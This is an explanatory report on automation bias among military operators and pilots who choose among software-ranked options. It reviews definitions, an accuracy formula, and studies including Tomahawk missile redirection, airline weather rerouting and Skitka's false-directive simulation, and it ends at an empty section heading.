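# Automation bias when military operators choose among options ranked by software

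## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when evidence against that output is available. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It has since become an ongoing concern with decision-support systems, which inform or recommend choices that people then make. Military staffs use such software to propose targets, weapons, routes and whole plans, often as a list of options that the software has ranked by merit. A person still makes the final choice, but the value of having them do so depends largely on how they respond when the top-ranked option is wrong.

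Suppose an operator has one minute to pick one of three routes for a supply convoy. The software ranks the northern route first based on yesterday's map data, but a message on a second screen reports that the bridge on that route fell overnight. The operator will pick another route after reading the message, but will probably pick the northern one otherwise. On most days, there is no such message and the northern route is the best, so reading everything on the second screen uses up most of the minute without improving the choice.

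### The errors and their names

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka brought the term "automation bias" into use in a 1996 book chapter, *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*. They used it to describe people following a computer's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error happens when someone acts on wrong computer advice, either without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it, such as when an operator follows the software's advice and sends a convoy to a fallen bridge. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the computer did not flag it. For example, an operator whose software normally marks minefields may overlook one that a patrol reported only in a text message. Ranked lists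 mostly lead to commission errors, but they can also cause something close to an omission error, since an operator may never think of a good route that the software left off the list.

The 1996 definition describes a way of thinking, while later definitions tend to describe a result. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University, defines the bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. An operator who takes the top route without reading it, from software that is nearly always right, has used a shortcut but may not have relied on the software too much. Judging whether the operator over-relied on it requires measuring how often the software is right and what the operator could have done without it.

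Complacency, which is related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less often than its record and the consequences of a failure would justify. It concerns how operators monitor the system, whereas automation bias concerns the decision that follows. A complacent operator can go for months without making an error if the software is right throughout.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the rejection of computer advice that is right or better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people lose confidence in a statistical forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have watched the algorithm outperform the human. In the convoy example, an operator with this aversion overrides a good route today because they remember one bad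 route from last week.

Over-reliance on software advice is not necessarily more common than under-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help. On average, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right. Both rates were much higher in some situations. When several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct first guesses more than 10% of the time. When one AI backed a team's own wrong answer, the rate of missed help rose to 64.5%. Answering questions in a team is very different from routing a convoy, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will simply take a computer's advice.

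### Where a ranked list falls on the automation scale

Engineers usually describe how much of a decision the computer does with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. In the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, the levels run as follows, from the bottom:

1. The system offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
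3. It narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an action if the user approves.
6. It allows the user a limited time for a veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then informs the user.
8. It acts, and informs the user only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the user only if the system determines that this is necessary.
10. It acts alone.

An unranked shortlist, which shows the options the software has found feasible in no order of merit, belongs at level 3, and a single recommendation belongs at level 4. The scale has no separate level for a ranked list. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, reworded the lower levels so that the computer suggests many alternatives at level 2, prioritises them at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. This wording puts a ranked list at level 3.

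The placement is a little generous. A ranked list shows alternatives, as a shortlist does, but it also has a first entry, and an operator short of time can treat that entry as a recommendation and ignore the rest. The other entries might instead prompt a comparison that a single recommendation would not. The scale can't show which of these happens, because it classifies systems by what the computer does and doesn't measure how much thinking the person still does. Because operators might use a ranked list in either way, an experiment on single recommendations is only indirect evidence about ranked lists.

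For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA chapter advises designers to go no further than suggesting a preferred alternative. Shortlists, ranked lists and single recommendations all stay within that limit, so a designer could follow the advice and still produce a display that leads operators to accept wrong options.

### Why people take the top option

The most developed explanation is about attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set it out in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of one process. An operator has several tasks and not enough attention for all of them. The automated task has been going well, so the operator moves attention from it to the others. When nothing bad happens, this seems to confirm the choice, and the operator checks even less. When the software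 eventually gives wrong advice, the operator either does not look at the contrary evidence or looks at it without taking it in. If the operator does notice a failure, some checking resumes.

If this is right, errors should increase when the operator is busy and after a long run of good advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The FAA chapter, written seven years earlier, had predicted that training would help, though mainly with commission errors by people new to automation.

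There are at least four other explanations, and several could be true at once.

The simplest explanation of automation bias is that people avoid the effort of checking when an answer is already on the screen. Unlike the attentional account, this explanation applies even to an operator with nothing else to do. If it is correct, making the evidence quicker to read should reduce the errors.

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first value or suggestion. An anchored operator examines the second and third routes, but compares each with the first and asks whether it is clearly better. If anchoring explains the operator's choice, ranking matters a great deal, and shuffling the same three options should change what people choose.

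Some people may defer to the computer as an authority, much as a junior officer defers to a senior one. They see the message about the bridge but assume that the software has already taken it into account. More time and a clearer display would do little to help, because these operators have the evidence and discount it. Skitka designed three scenario studies to test this possibility, with automated and non-automated information made equally prominent so that a failure to look could not explain the choices.

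Finally, accepting the top option may be reasonable. If the software is right 90% of the time, and an operator working alone for a minute would be right 75% of the time, then an operator with no time to check should always accept the top option. Doing so is not bias, even though it leads to a commission error in one case out of ten. A high rate of acceptance is therefore not enough to show bias.

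*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a paper on reliability and task difficulty, cites earlier work suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability, the share of cases in which its advice is right, is below about 70–75%. The paper also notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, which should make them too sceptical of its advice.

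People do not always use an aid in line with what they believe about it. In the first of Skitka's experiments, students flew a simple computer simulation in which an automated aid issued directives. The directives were right 94% of the time. The students estimated about 82% on average, and they knew that their gauges and map were always accurate. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six directives that those instruments contradicted. This is hard to explain if people defer to the computer because they think it knows best. It is also hard to explain as a reasonable bet, unless checking the gauges took too much attention away from other work. It may have, because the students also had a continuous tracking task that demanded most of their attention. The attentional account fits this result best, although the result alone does not rule out that the students were saving effort.

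### An accuracy formula

Four numbers are enough to describe an operator working with a ranked list:

- *r* is the chance that the top option is right.
- *a* is the chance that the operator accepts the top option when it is right.
- *b* is the chance that the operator accepts it when it is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the operator, having rejected a wrong top option, finds the right alternative.

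Assume that each list contains exactly one right option, so that rejecting a right top option is always a mistake. There are then two ways to end up with the right choice. The operator can accept a right top option, which happens with probability *r·a*. Or the operator can reject a wrong one and find the right alternative, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)·*c*. Adding them gives

**accuracy = *r·a* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)·*c***

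Automation bias shows up in *b*, and algorithm aversion in a low *a*.

Suppose the software ranks the right option first 90% of the time (*r* = 0.9), and operators who reject a wrong top option find the right alternative 80% of the time (*c* = 0.8). A trusting operator accepts 98% of right top options and 70% of wrong ones. A sceptical operator accepts 85% of right top options and 30% of wrong ones. Over 1,000 decisions, the two operators would perform as follows.

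| Outcome | Trusting operator | Sceptical operator |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right top option | 882 | 765 |
| Rejects a wrong one and finds the right alternative | 24 | 56 |
| **Right choices** | **906** | **821** |
| Accepts a wrong top option | 70 | 30 |
| Rejects a right top option | 18 | 135 |
| Rejects a wrong one and picks another wrong one | 6 | 14 |

The trusting operator is right 90.6% of the time and the sceptic 82.1%, even though the trusting operator accepts wrong advice in 7% of all cases and the sceptic in only 3%. The sceptic is also much better at telling good advice from bad, with a gap between *a* and *b* of 55 percentage points, compared with 28 for the trusting operator. This skill adds little to the sceptic's overall accuracy because the advice is right in nine cases out of ten, and rejecting it in those cases is an error.

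A third operator, who accepts everything without looking, would score exactly *r*, or 90%. Compared with that, the trusting operator's judgement adds six right choices in a thousand, and the sceptic's subtracts 79. Which of the two is more accurate depends on how often the software is right. With the same habits, they would be equally accurate if *r* fell to about 71%, and the sceptic would be more accurate below that.

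Accuracy also counts all errors equally, though in war some do more harm than others. Rejecting a good route may delay the convoy by an hour, while accepting the route with the fallen bridge may lead to the convoy's loss. If accepting a wrong top option is *k* times as harmful as any other error, the trusting operator's errors do 70*k* + 24 units of harm per 1,000 decisions and the sceptic's do 30*k* + 149. The sceptic does less harm overall only if *k* is more than about 3.1. If picking another wrong option after rejecting the first is just as harmful as accepting the first, the threshold rises to about 3.7.

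Whether a ratio of three or four is plausible depends on the decision. The true ratio may be far higher for a strike on the wrong building, and close to one for a choice between two adequate supply routes. Any claim that operators trust their software too much depends on a judgement about this ratio, which is better stated openly.

### What a study has to measure

Researchers who study AI advice use measures close to *a* and *b*. In many of their experiments, a person first answers alone, then sees the advice and may change the answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the first answer differs from the AI's. It measures over-reliance (roughly *b*) as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer, and under-reliance (roughly 1 − *a*) as the share of cases with right advice in which the person does not switch. *Measuring and mitigating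 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some studies report only whether a person and an AI together were more accurate than the person alone.

That comparison can give a good result even when people become no better at spotting bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance based on the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four displays of advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. With the plainest display, participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice on 61.8% of trials. With the richest, which added explanations and separate advice for each type of data, they did so on 66.9%. But the richer displays only made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

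The score rose anyway because, under the formula, raising *a* and *b* together by one percentage point changes accuracy by *r* − (1 − *r*)·*c* points, which is a gain of at least half a point at 75% reliability. Participants who followed the AI on every trial would have scored 75%, so even with the best display, people would have scored higher by relying on it more.

Skitka's simulation is a more worrying case of an average obscuring automation bias, because students with the automated aid scored higher overall but much lower when it failed. Forty students had the aid and forty worked without it. Out of 100 events, the aided group responded correctly to 88.67 on average and the unaided group to 83.68. But the aid gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong directive for six others. Of the six without a prompt, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students 0.18. Subtracting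 the scores on the 88 ordinary events from the totals leaves about 5.6 correct responses out of 12 for the aided group and 11.8 for the unaided group. The aided group scored higher overall because the aid failed on so few events. If it had failed on more than about a fifth of them, and the students had behaved in the same way, the aided group would have scored lower.

A study of ranked lists therefore needs wrong-advice trials, in which the experimenter deliberately puts an incorrect option at the top, because *b* cannot be estimated without them. But a participant who makes 20 decisions with 90% reliable software sees only two wrong top options, which is very little data. Adding more makes the software less reliable, and people tend to check a less reliable aid more closely, so the experiment becomes less like the situation it was meant to represent.

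Measuring automation bias also requires a comparison group that does the same task without the advice. Suppose 70% of operators accept a wrong top option. If half of the unaided operators pick that same option, the list accounts for only 20 of those 70 percentage points. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that an observer cannot infer reliance from an individual decision when the person's first choice and the advice agree. Laboratory studies can get around this by asking for a first choice before showing the advice. But this procedure is a poor model of the operator with the convoy, who sees the ranking before forming any view of the routes. For that operator, the unaided group is the only way to estimate what the choice would have been without the ranking.

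## Redirecting Tomahawk missiles with and without a ranked list

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. Earlier Tomahawks flew to the target planners had set before launch. The new missile could also circle over an area until a target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that revealed its position when it began to transmit. A controller would then have to decide which missile to send. A single strike might involve as many as 128 missiles. Because the system did not exist yet, there were no experienced controllers to ask how they would choose.

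In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should rank the candidates. Each participant in their Navy-funded experiment chose once with a ranking and once without, and half of them were given a wrong ranking. The experiment is a fairly direct test of a ranked list, but a gap in its design affects what the result means.

### The choice and the display

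Cummings and Guerlain treated the decision as two tasks. The first is to find the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead, which a computer can do quickly because the rules are fixed. The second is to pick the best of those missiles, and "best" is harder to define. An intelligence agency may expect another target to appear soon, so it might be worth holding back the missile that best suits the present target. Or one missile's communications may be getting worse. A controller can weigh facts like these, but an algorithm with no input for them will rank the missiles without considering them.

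They mapped the decision on a "decision ladder", a kind of diagram from the 1970s that shows the steps in a decision and what a person knows after each one. A recommendation can let the controller skip steps. They ran the experiment because they worried that controllers would go straight from seeing the target to picking a missile, without comparing the candidates or learning what each choice would give up.

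The display was a table called a decision matrix. Each row represented a missile that could still change course, and each column represented a target in the strike, with the new target's column in red. A shaded cell with a D showed where a missile was already going. An empty cell meant the missile could not go to that target. A time in brackets meant it could, and showed how long the controller had left to decide.

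The ranked version added a circle beside each of the three candidate missiles for the new target. A white circle meant a poor fit, and a solid black circle meant the best fit. The algorithm calculated fit from the time to impact, the priorities already assigned to the missile and the target, and the missile's ability to loiter, including its remaining loiter time.

So shading, rather than position on the page, showed how the options ranked. This may matter because shading can show that the second-best option is nearly as good as the best, which a plain numbered list can't, and because a person reading down the column would not necessarily see the best option first.

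### What the students did

The participants were undergraduates from a University of Virginia class on human–machine interfaces. They trained for about an hour and a half, including six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on reading the matrix. Six of the original 70 did too poorly to continue, which left 64.

Each student did two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without. The experimenters described a scenario aloud, projected a map of the missiles and targets at the front of the classroom and handed out the matrix on paper. Students circled their answers while classmates timed them with stopwatches. For half of the students, the aided trial included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong. Cummings and Guerlain varied the order of the trials so that practice would not favour either display.

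The ranking made students decide significantly faster (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The effect was large (partial eta squared = .374), with the ranking accounting for about 37% of the variation in decision time not explained by other factors in the analysis. Cummings and Guerlain do not report the difference in seconds.

The ranking had no significant overall effect on accuracy (p = .222). But in the aided trials, students gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024).

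The overall comparison is a poor guide to how a working system would perform, because the recommendation was wrong in half of the aided trials. A system in service would presumably be right much more often, and in the experiment any gain from the correct rankings could have cancelled a loss from the wrong ones. The drop in accuracy is the more interesting result, and it is usually the one people mean when they cite the experiment as evidence of automation bias.

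### Whether the ranking caused the drop

Cummings and Guerlain describe the conflicting intelligence only for aided trials. If no unaided student received it, the students with the wrong recommendation not only had circles that pointed to the wrong missile but also had a harder problem, because they had to combine the matrix with a report from outside it. Students without circles might have found that hard too. Only an unaided group with the same intelligence could have separated the two effects. Without one, the ranking might be responsible for anywhere from none to all of the drop.

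Cummings and Guerlain also used the McNemar test for a comparison it doesn't suit. The test is meant for paired yes-or-no results, such as the same person's answers on two occasions. It compares the number of people who changed from right to wrong with the number who changed from wrong to right, to see whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. That works for aided and unaided trials, since every student did both. But no student received both right and wrong recommendations, so that comparison is between two separate groups of 32, and the usual choice would be a chi-square test or Fisher's exact test.

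The right test might well have given a similar answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 28 of the 32 students with a right recommendation chose correctly, and 20 of the 32 with a wrong one. An ordinary chi-square test gives a p-value of about .02, or about .04 with the standard correction for small samples. But a result of this size can depend on one or two people. If one more student in the better group had chosen wrongly, the corrected p-value would have been about .09.

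The 32 students who saw a wrong recommendation also did an unaided trial. Comparing each student's two answers with a McNemar test would have been better, provided that the unaided problem included the same kind of intelligence, but Cummings and Guerlain do not report that comparison. They say that their tests fail to establish cause and effect for accuracy, and conclude only that the results "suggest" a bias.

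Even a clean drop in accuracy would not show how often students took the top option when it was wrong, because a student could reject the black circle and still pick the wrong missile from the other two. The published results do not separate these two mistakes, so they give no value for *b*, the chance that an operator accepts a wrong top option.

If the ranking did mislead the students, inattention is probably not the main reason. They had no other task, and apart from the practice sessions they had no run of good advice to make them careless. It seems likelier that they were saving effort, anchored on the black circle, or assumed the algorithm had already allowed for the intelligence. Students took no longer with a wrong recommendation than with a right one, which is weak evidence that they didn't notice the conflict and work through it, since doing so might have slowed them down. But the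 intelligence may have been quick to apply, and 64 students may have been too few to reveal a modest delay.

It is unclear which way the setting skewed the result. The students were not naval officers and may not have known how much weight an intelligence report deserves, but they were taking a course on human–machine interfaces, so they may have been warier of software than most people. Cummings and Guerlain defend the paper prototype by citing research in which paper and computer versions led to similar usability findings. That research was about testing websites, and a paper prototype can reveal a confusing label without reproducing the influence of a live recommendation when a missile is running out of fuel.

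### Dropping the ranking

The designers left the ranking out of the more realistic simulator they built next. Software would still identify the missiles that could reach the new target and fill in their cells, but the controller would choose among them without the circles. The designers presented this as a cautious starting point for a new weapon system and planned to reconsider recommendations once they had seen how people made the choice.

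The paper's labels for levels of automation are confusing. Cummings and Guerlain use Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. When they discuss possible designs, they put a list of the three best missiles at level 4, but when they describe the experiment, they put the ranking of three missiles at level 2. They put the matrix without circles at level 1, which their table defines as no assistance, although that matrix already excluded missiles that could not be sent. They count that filtering as a separate step, at level 7. Both groups relied on a filter, so the experiment did not compare some automation with none.

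A system that handles only part of a decision is hard to rate with a single number. Cummings and Bruni (2009), in *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*, later proposed rating three roles separately: the generator, which produces possible solutions, the decider, which makes the choice, and the moderator, which keeps the process moving. Under that scheme, the computer does most of the generating in the revised Tomahawk display, and the controller does all of the deciding. A ranking blurs this division because the software does part of the deciding, even though the person still formally makes the choice.

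There was a case for dropping the circles that didn't depend on the p-value. Cummings and Guerlain point out that redirecting a million-dollar missile wrongly can have severe consequences, and a few seconds saved may be worth little to a controller who has several minutes to decide. They were also designing for situations in which they expected the algorithm to lack relevant information. On the data alone, one might have kept the circles and run a better experiment, because the evidence for a gain in speed was strong and the evidence for a loss of accuracy was weak.

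Operators could still rely too much on the software without the ranking, because its filter could wrongly leave a cell empty. The experiment included no trial in which the filter was wrong, so it can't show whether people check a shortlist more carefully than a ranking.

### Busier controllers and tighter deadlines

The classroom experiment also left out the other work a controller would have to do. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, reports on tests of the later simulator with 42 Navy participants. The simulator showed a map on one screen and the decision matrix beside a chat window on the other. Participants had to redirect missiles while answering questions from superiors, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time.

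The experimenters repeatedly told participants to put redirecting missiles first and chat last, but many answered the chat messages first. Those still replying ten seconds after the alert for a new target tended to score lower overall (a correlation of −0.29, p = .008). Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because the experiment was not designed to test this, and the analysis did not concern ranking. It still suggests why results from the classroom might understate the risk. Intelligence that contradicts a ranking could easily arrive as one message among many, and a busy controller may not read it in time or may not see that it matters.

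In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues at MIT later studied a related task. Participants planned a strike by matching missiles on ships to a set of missions. Each missile had to have the right navigation equipment and warhead. Within those limits, participants were to favour high-priority missions, missiles with a better chance of hitting, and ships due back in port soon. They could match missiles to missions by hand or press a button for a computer-generated plan, which always met the equipment and warhead requirements but usually wasn't the best plan available.

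The researchers analysed data from 16 people, most of them from MIT, who each did two five-minute scenarios. One scenario ran without interruption. In the other, new orders arrived with 90 seconds left and reversed the missions' order of importance. The odds of making more calls to the automation were about twice as high in the scenario with new orders (p = .01, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42).

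Boussemart and colleagues attribute the increase to time pressure. To check that the two scenarios were similar, they compared the first three and a half minutes of each and found no significant difference in calls. But the new orders also gave people a second planning problem, and someone who has to plan twice has more reasons to press the button. A version with the same new orders and plenty of time would have separated the two explanations.

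Other behaviour changed less. The researchers tracked three common sequences of actions, which made up about 85% of what people did on the screen, and found no significant shift between scenarios. Overall performance did not differ significantly either. The deadline may have been too mild to hurt performance, or the extra help may have made up for it. People also did better in their second scenario, whichever it was, so some were probably still learning the task.

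The study can't show automation bias, because it had no trials with wrong advice and participants could ask for a plan without accepting it uncritically. Its clearest anecdotes are about under-reliance. Some participants refused to use the automation because they did not know how it worked and had heard that its plans were imperfect. Several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best score in the harder scenario went to someone who trusted the algorithm, asked for a new plan and then improved it by changing a pair of assignments. A designer would want people to use such a tool in roughly this way, though this is only one person's result.

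Recommendations can also distract people without persuading them to accept anything wrong. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, describes an experiment in which 12 participants supervised four simulated drones. One version of the software highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended moving a strike time to reduce the workload. Operators with these recommendations became preoccupied with perfecting the whole schedule. The software couldn't help them do that, because it fixed one conflict at a time and could create another later. Operators showed the clearest signs of automation bias with a different version, which armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator intervened.

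These findings don't show that computer advice is harmful in strike planning generally. Cummings and Bruni (2010), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, compared three ways of dividing a mission-planning task between people and software and found that none was clearly best on every measure. The choice depended on whether the designer cared most about workload, performance or something else.

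### Who answers for the choice

Cummings also argues, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. A commander who redirects a missile from a thousand miles away is already far from the consequences. A recommendation can add to that distance by letting the commander feel that the software made the choice.

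Her argument covers automated recommendations in general, but it applies readily to a ranking. An officer who sends the missile with the black circle can say that it was the top option, while one who sends another missile has to explain why. With an unranked shortlist, both would have to give a reason. The ranking therefore changes how much an officer has to justify each choice, even if the software's manual leaves the decision entirely to the officer.

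Cummings's evidence is indirect. In one study she cites, interviews with 29 computer science students suggested that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. She also cites a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors. This suggests that people check more when they feel accountable, but it doesn't show that recommendations make them feel less accountable.

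Accountability could also encourage people to follow the software. If an organisation punishes an officer more harshly for overriding a good recommendation than for accepting a bad one, the officer's safest career choice is to take the top option every time. What people have to justify probably matters as much as whether they have to justify anything. In the experiment that Cummings cites, participants were asked about their strategies as well as their results, which is quite different from blaming them whenever they depart from the computer's advice.

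Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Tomahawk experiment, with or without the missing group. A recent study, *Black Box Warfare*, tested a close replica of a real AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In contrast, it found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and the aversion was strongest where the expected collateral damage was high (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

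These personnel relied on the software least when the choice was most terrible, whereas one might expect the reverse if people used recommendations mainly to escape responsibility. Rejecting the advice might also be a way to avoid blame, since an officer may find it easier to defend a decision not to strike.

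## Pilots given flight plans, alarms and icing advice

The Tomahawk experiment had no comparison group that faced the same awkward problem without a ranking, but an older study of airline pilots did. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 pilots the same four rerouting problems and varied how much the computer helped. In one problem, the computer's route was poor. People often miscite the paper's 40% figure as the share of pilots shown the computer's plan who reasoned little or not at all.

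### Rerouting around thunderstorms

Airline crews often have to change route in flight because of weather, weighing storms and turbulence against wind, fuel and arrival time. The pilots in the study came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the software and about as long on the problems. One screen showed a map with current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead. The other compared the fuel and arrival times of up to four routes.

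Ten of the pilots had to draw their own routes by clicking on navigation points, while the software filled in fuel, times and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and as soon as the problem loaded, the software also showed them a detour that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The experimenters told these pilots they could accept the detour, keep the original route or develop their own.

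The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in problems 2 and 4, a route on the same side of the storm.

| Problem | Quality of the computer's route | Drew their own | Could ask for a route | Saw a route at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Better than the alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Reasonable, but the storm was moving that way | 5 | 5 | 7 |

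In problem 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of the ten who drew their own routes kept farther from it. Drawing one leg at a time made them look closely at a fork where one branch ran near the forecast storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Most of the other 20 pilots looked at the finished route on a national map and were satisfied. Four of the ten also worked out a detour to the south in detail, which none of the other 20 did. Both the closer and the wider routes were acceptable, so the computer's help changed how pilots explored the problem without making their choices worse.

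In problem 2, it improved their choices. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, where the storm looked smaller, and flew into headwinds. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind map. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

Problem 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. A western detour was safer because summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two could have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who were immediately shown the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to draw their own routes.

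Those two numbers are close to what a study of ranked lists would have to measure. The chance of accepting wrong advice, *b*, is 40%, and pilots working without suggestions made the same choice 10% of the time, so the estimated effect of the suggestion is 30 percentage points. But with ten pilots in each group, the estimate is very rough. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .30. The differences in problems 1 and 2 were statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that suggestions change what pilots do than that they lead pilots into danger.

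If the results are taken at face value, the suggestion kept four in ten pilots from choosing a slow route in problem 2 and led three in ten to choose a risky one in problem 3. If nine problems out of ten were like problem 2 and the tenth like problem 3, the suggestion would prevent twelve slow detours for every risky route it caused. Most airlines would probably accept twelve delays of eight minutes to keep one aircraft from flying between two merging thunderstorms. Advice that is right 90% of the time could therefore do more harm than good here, even though it would raise the share of good choices.

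Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can push them strongly towards a poor decision. The pilots' choices in problem 3 give little support to the emphasis on "early". Three of the ten who had to ask for a route also chose the eastern one, and a difference of one pilot could be due to chance.

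### Where the 40% comes from

The popular version of the finding combines two separate statements. The 40% figure refers to the four pilots out of ten who accepted the poor route in problem 3. Elsewhere, Layton and colleagues write that pilots who saw the computer's suggestion reasoned less, or not at all, about the uncertainty of the forecast. They give no percentage for this second statement, which applies only to reasoning about that uncertainty.

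Of the ten pilots who were shown the poor route at once, nine worked out detailed detours on more than one side of the storms. Only five of those who drew their own routes did this, as did three of those who could ask for a route. This reverses the pattern in problem 1, where the pilots with suggestions explored less.

Several of them still ended up on the eastern route, and their spoken comments show how. They noted the computer's route, then produced a western one by drawing it or by changing the limits and requesting another route from the software. They checked the western route and saw that moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They rejected it for that reason, saw no other plausible option and went back to the computer's route. They did not ask what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One of these pilots said in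 the debriefing that he would have preferred the western route after all.

Psychologists call this shortcut "elimination by aspects", which means ruling out an option because of a single fault instead of weighing all the merits and faults of each option. People do this even without computer advice. The one pilot who drew the eastern route himself chose each leg on local grounds, and he too said afterwards that the western route was better. A suggestion makes the habit more dangerous because it gives people an option to fall back on once they have ruled out the others.

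Layton and colleagues therefore object to "overreliance" as an explanation. They consider the label too shallow to help a designer, who needs to know what the screen led the pilot to look at and what the pilot was trying to do. They admit that they made a similar mistake when they designed problem 1 and did not foresee that some pilots would worry about the forecast and stay farther from the storm.

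Their account matters more for ranked lists than the 40% figure does, because one hope for such lists is that seeing a second and third option will make people compare. These pilots did compare, and some still chose badly because they treated the computer's route as the default and would replace it only with a route that had no faults. An operator could treat the first entry on a list the same way, rejecting the second option for one visible flaw without looking for flaws in the first.

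As a remedy, Layton and colleagues suggested that the software show the best route on each side of a storm, in effect an unranked shortlist, and let the pilot choose. They thought this might prompt pilots to look at the critical weather data, since pilots would need a reason to choose one route over another. But they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, and they did not test the idea.

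### An aid that missed events and invented others

Checking an alarm usually takes a glance, while evaluating a route takes several minutes, so one might expect people to catch false alarms easily. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the journal article on the student simulation that Skitka also described in the NASA report. The participants were undergraduates, although writers on aviation sometimes cite the results as if they came from pilots.

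Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the three figures that people usually repeat. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and obeyed 65% of its false directives. These figures agree with the averages in the NASA report, although the discussion in that report mistakenly puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%. Missing 41% of them leaves an accuracy of about 59%.

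All three figures are shares of events, not people, and individuals varied widely. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, 23% obeyed all six false directives and another 23% obeyed five. About a quarter obeyed two or fewer, including only one who obeyed none. The 65% average therefore describes few of them well, and a system that seems safe with one operator might be dangerous with another.

According to the summary of the 1999 article, students without an aid outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect one. They did so only on the events where the aid failed. The aided group scored higher overall, so citing the experiment as a case against automation without mentioning that score gives an incomplete account of the results.

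The false directives had no unaided comparison, because a student without the aid could not receive one. The missing comparison matters less here than in the Tomahawk experiment, because the correct response to a false directive was to do nothing. A student with normal gauges and no prompt would have had little reason to press a button, so the directives probably caused nearly all of these errors.

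It's harder to say what the 65% implies for ranked lists. The students could settle any doubt by reading a gauge or a map. An operator who doubts the top option on a list seldom has anything as decisive to check, so operators might accept the top option more often. But an operator choosing a target also has more at stake than a student earning course credit, and may check more carefully.

Skitka then tried several remedies with another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error, though that person had 75 multiplication problems to do as well as watching the screen. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference either.

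Training reduced obedience to false directives but did not reduce omission errors. Students given the ordinary instructions, which said they could check the directives, obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six false ones. Those told that they must check obeyed 3.31. A third group, taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error, obeyed 2.59, which was significantly fewer than either of the other groups but still 43% of the false directives. Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded that training does not prevent automation bias, which is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate".

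### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

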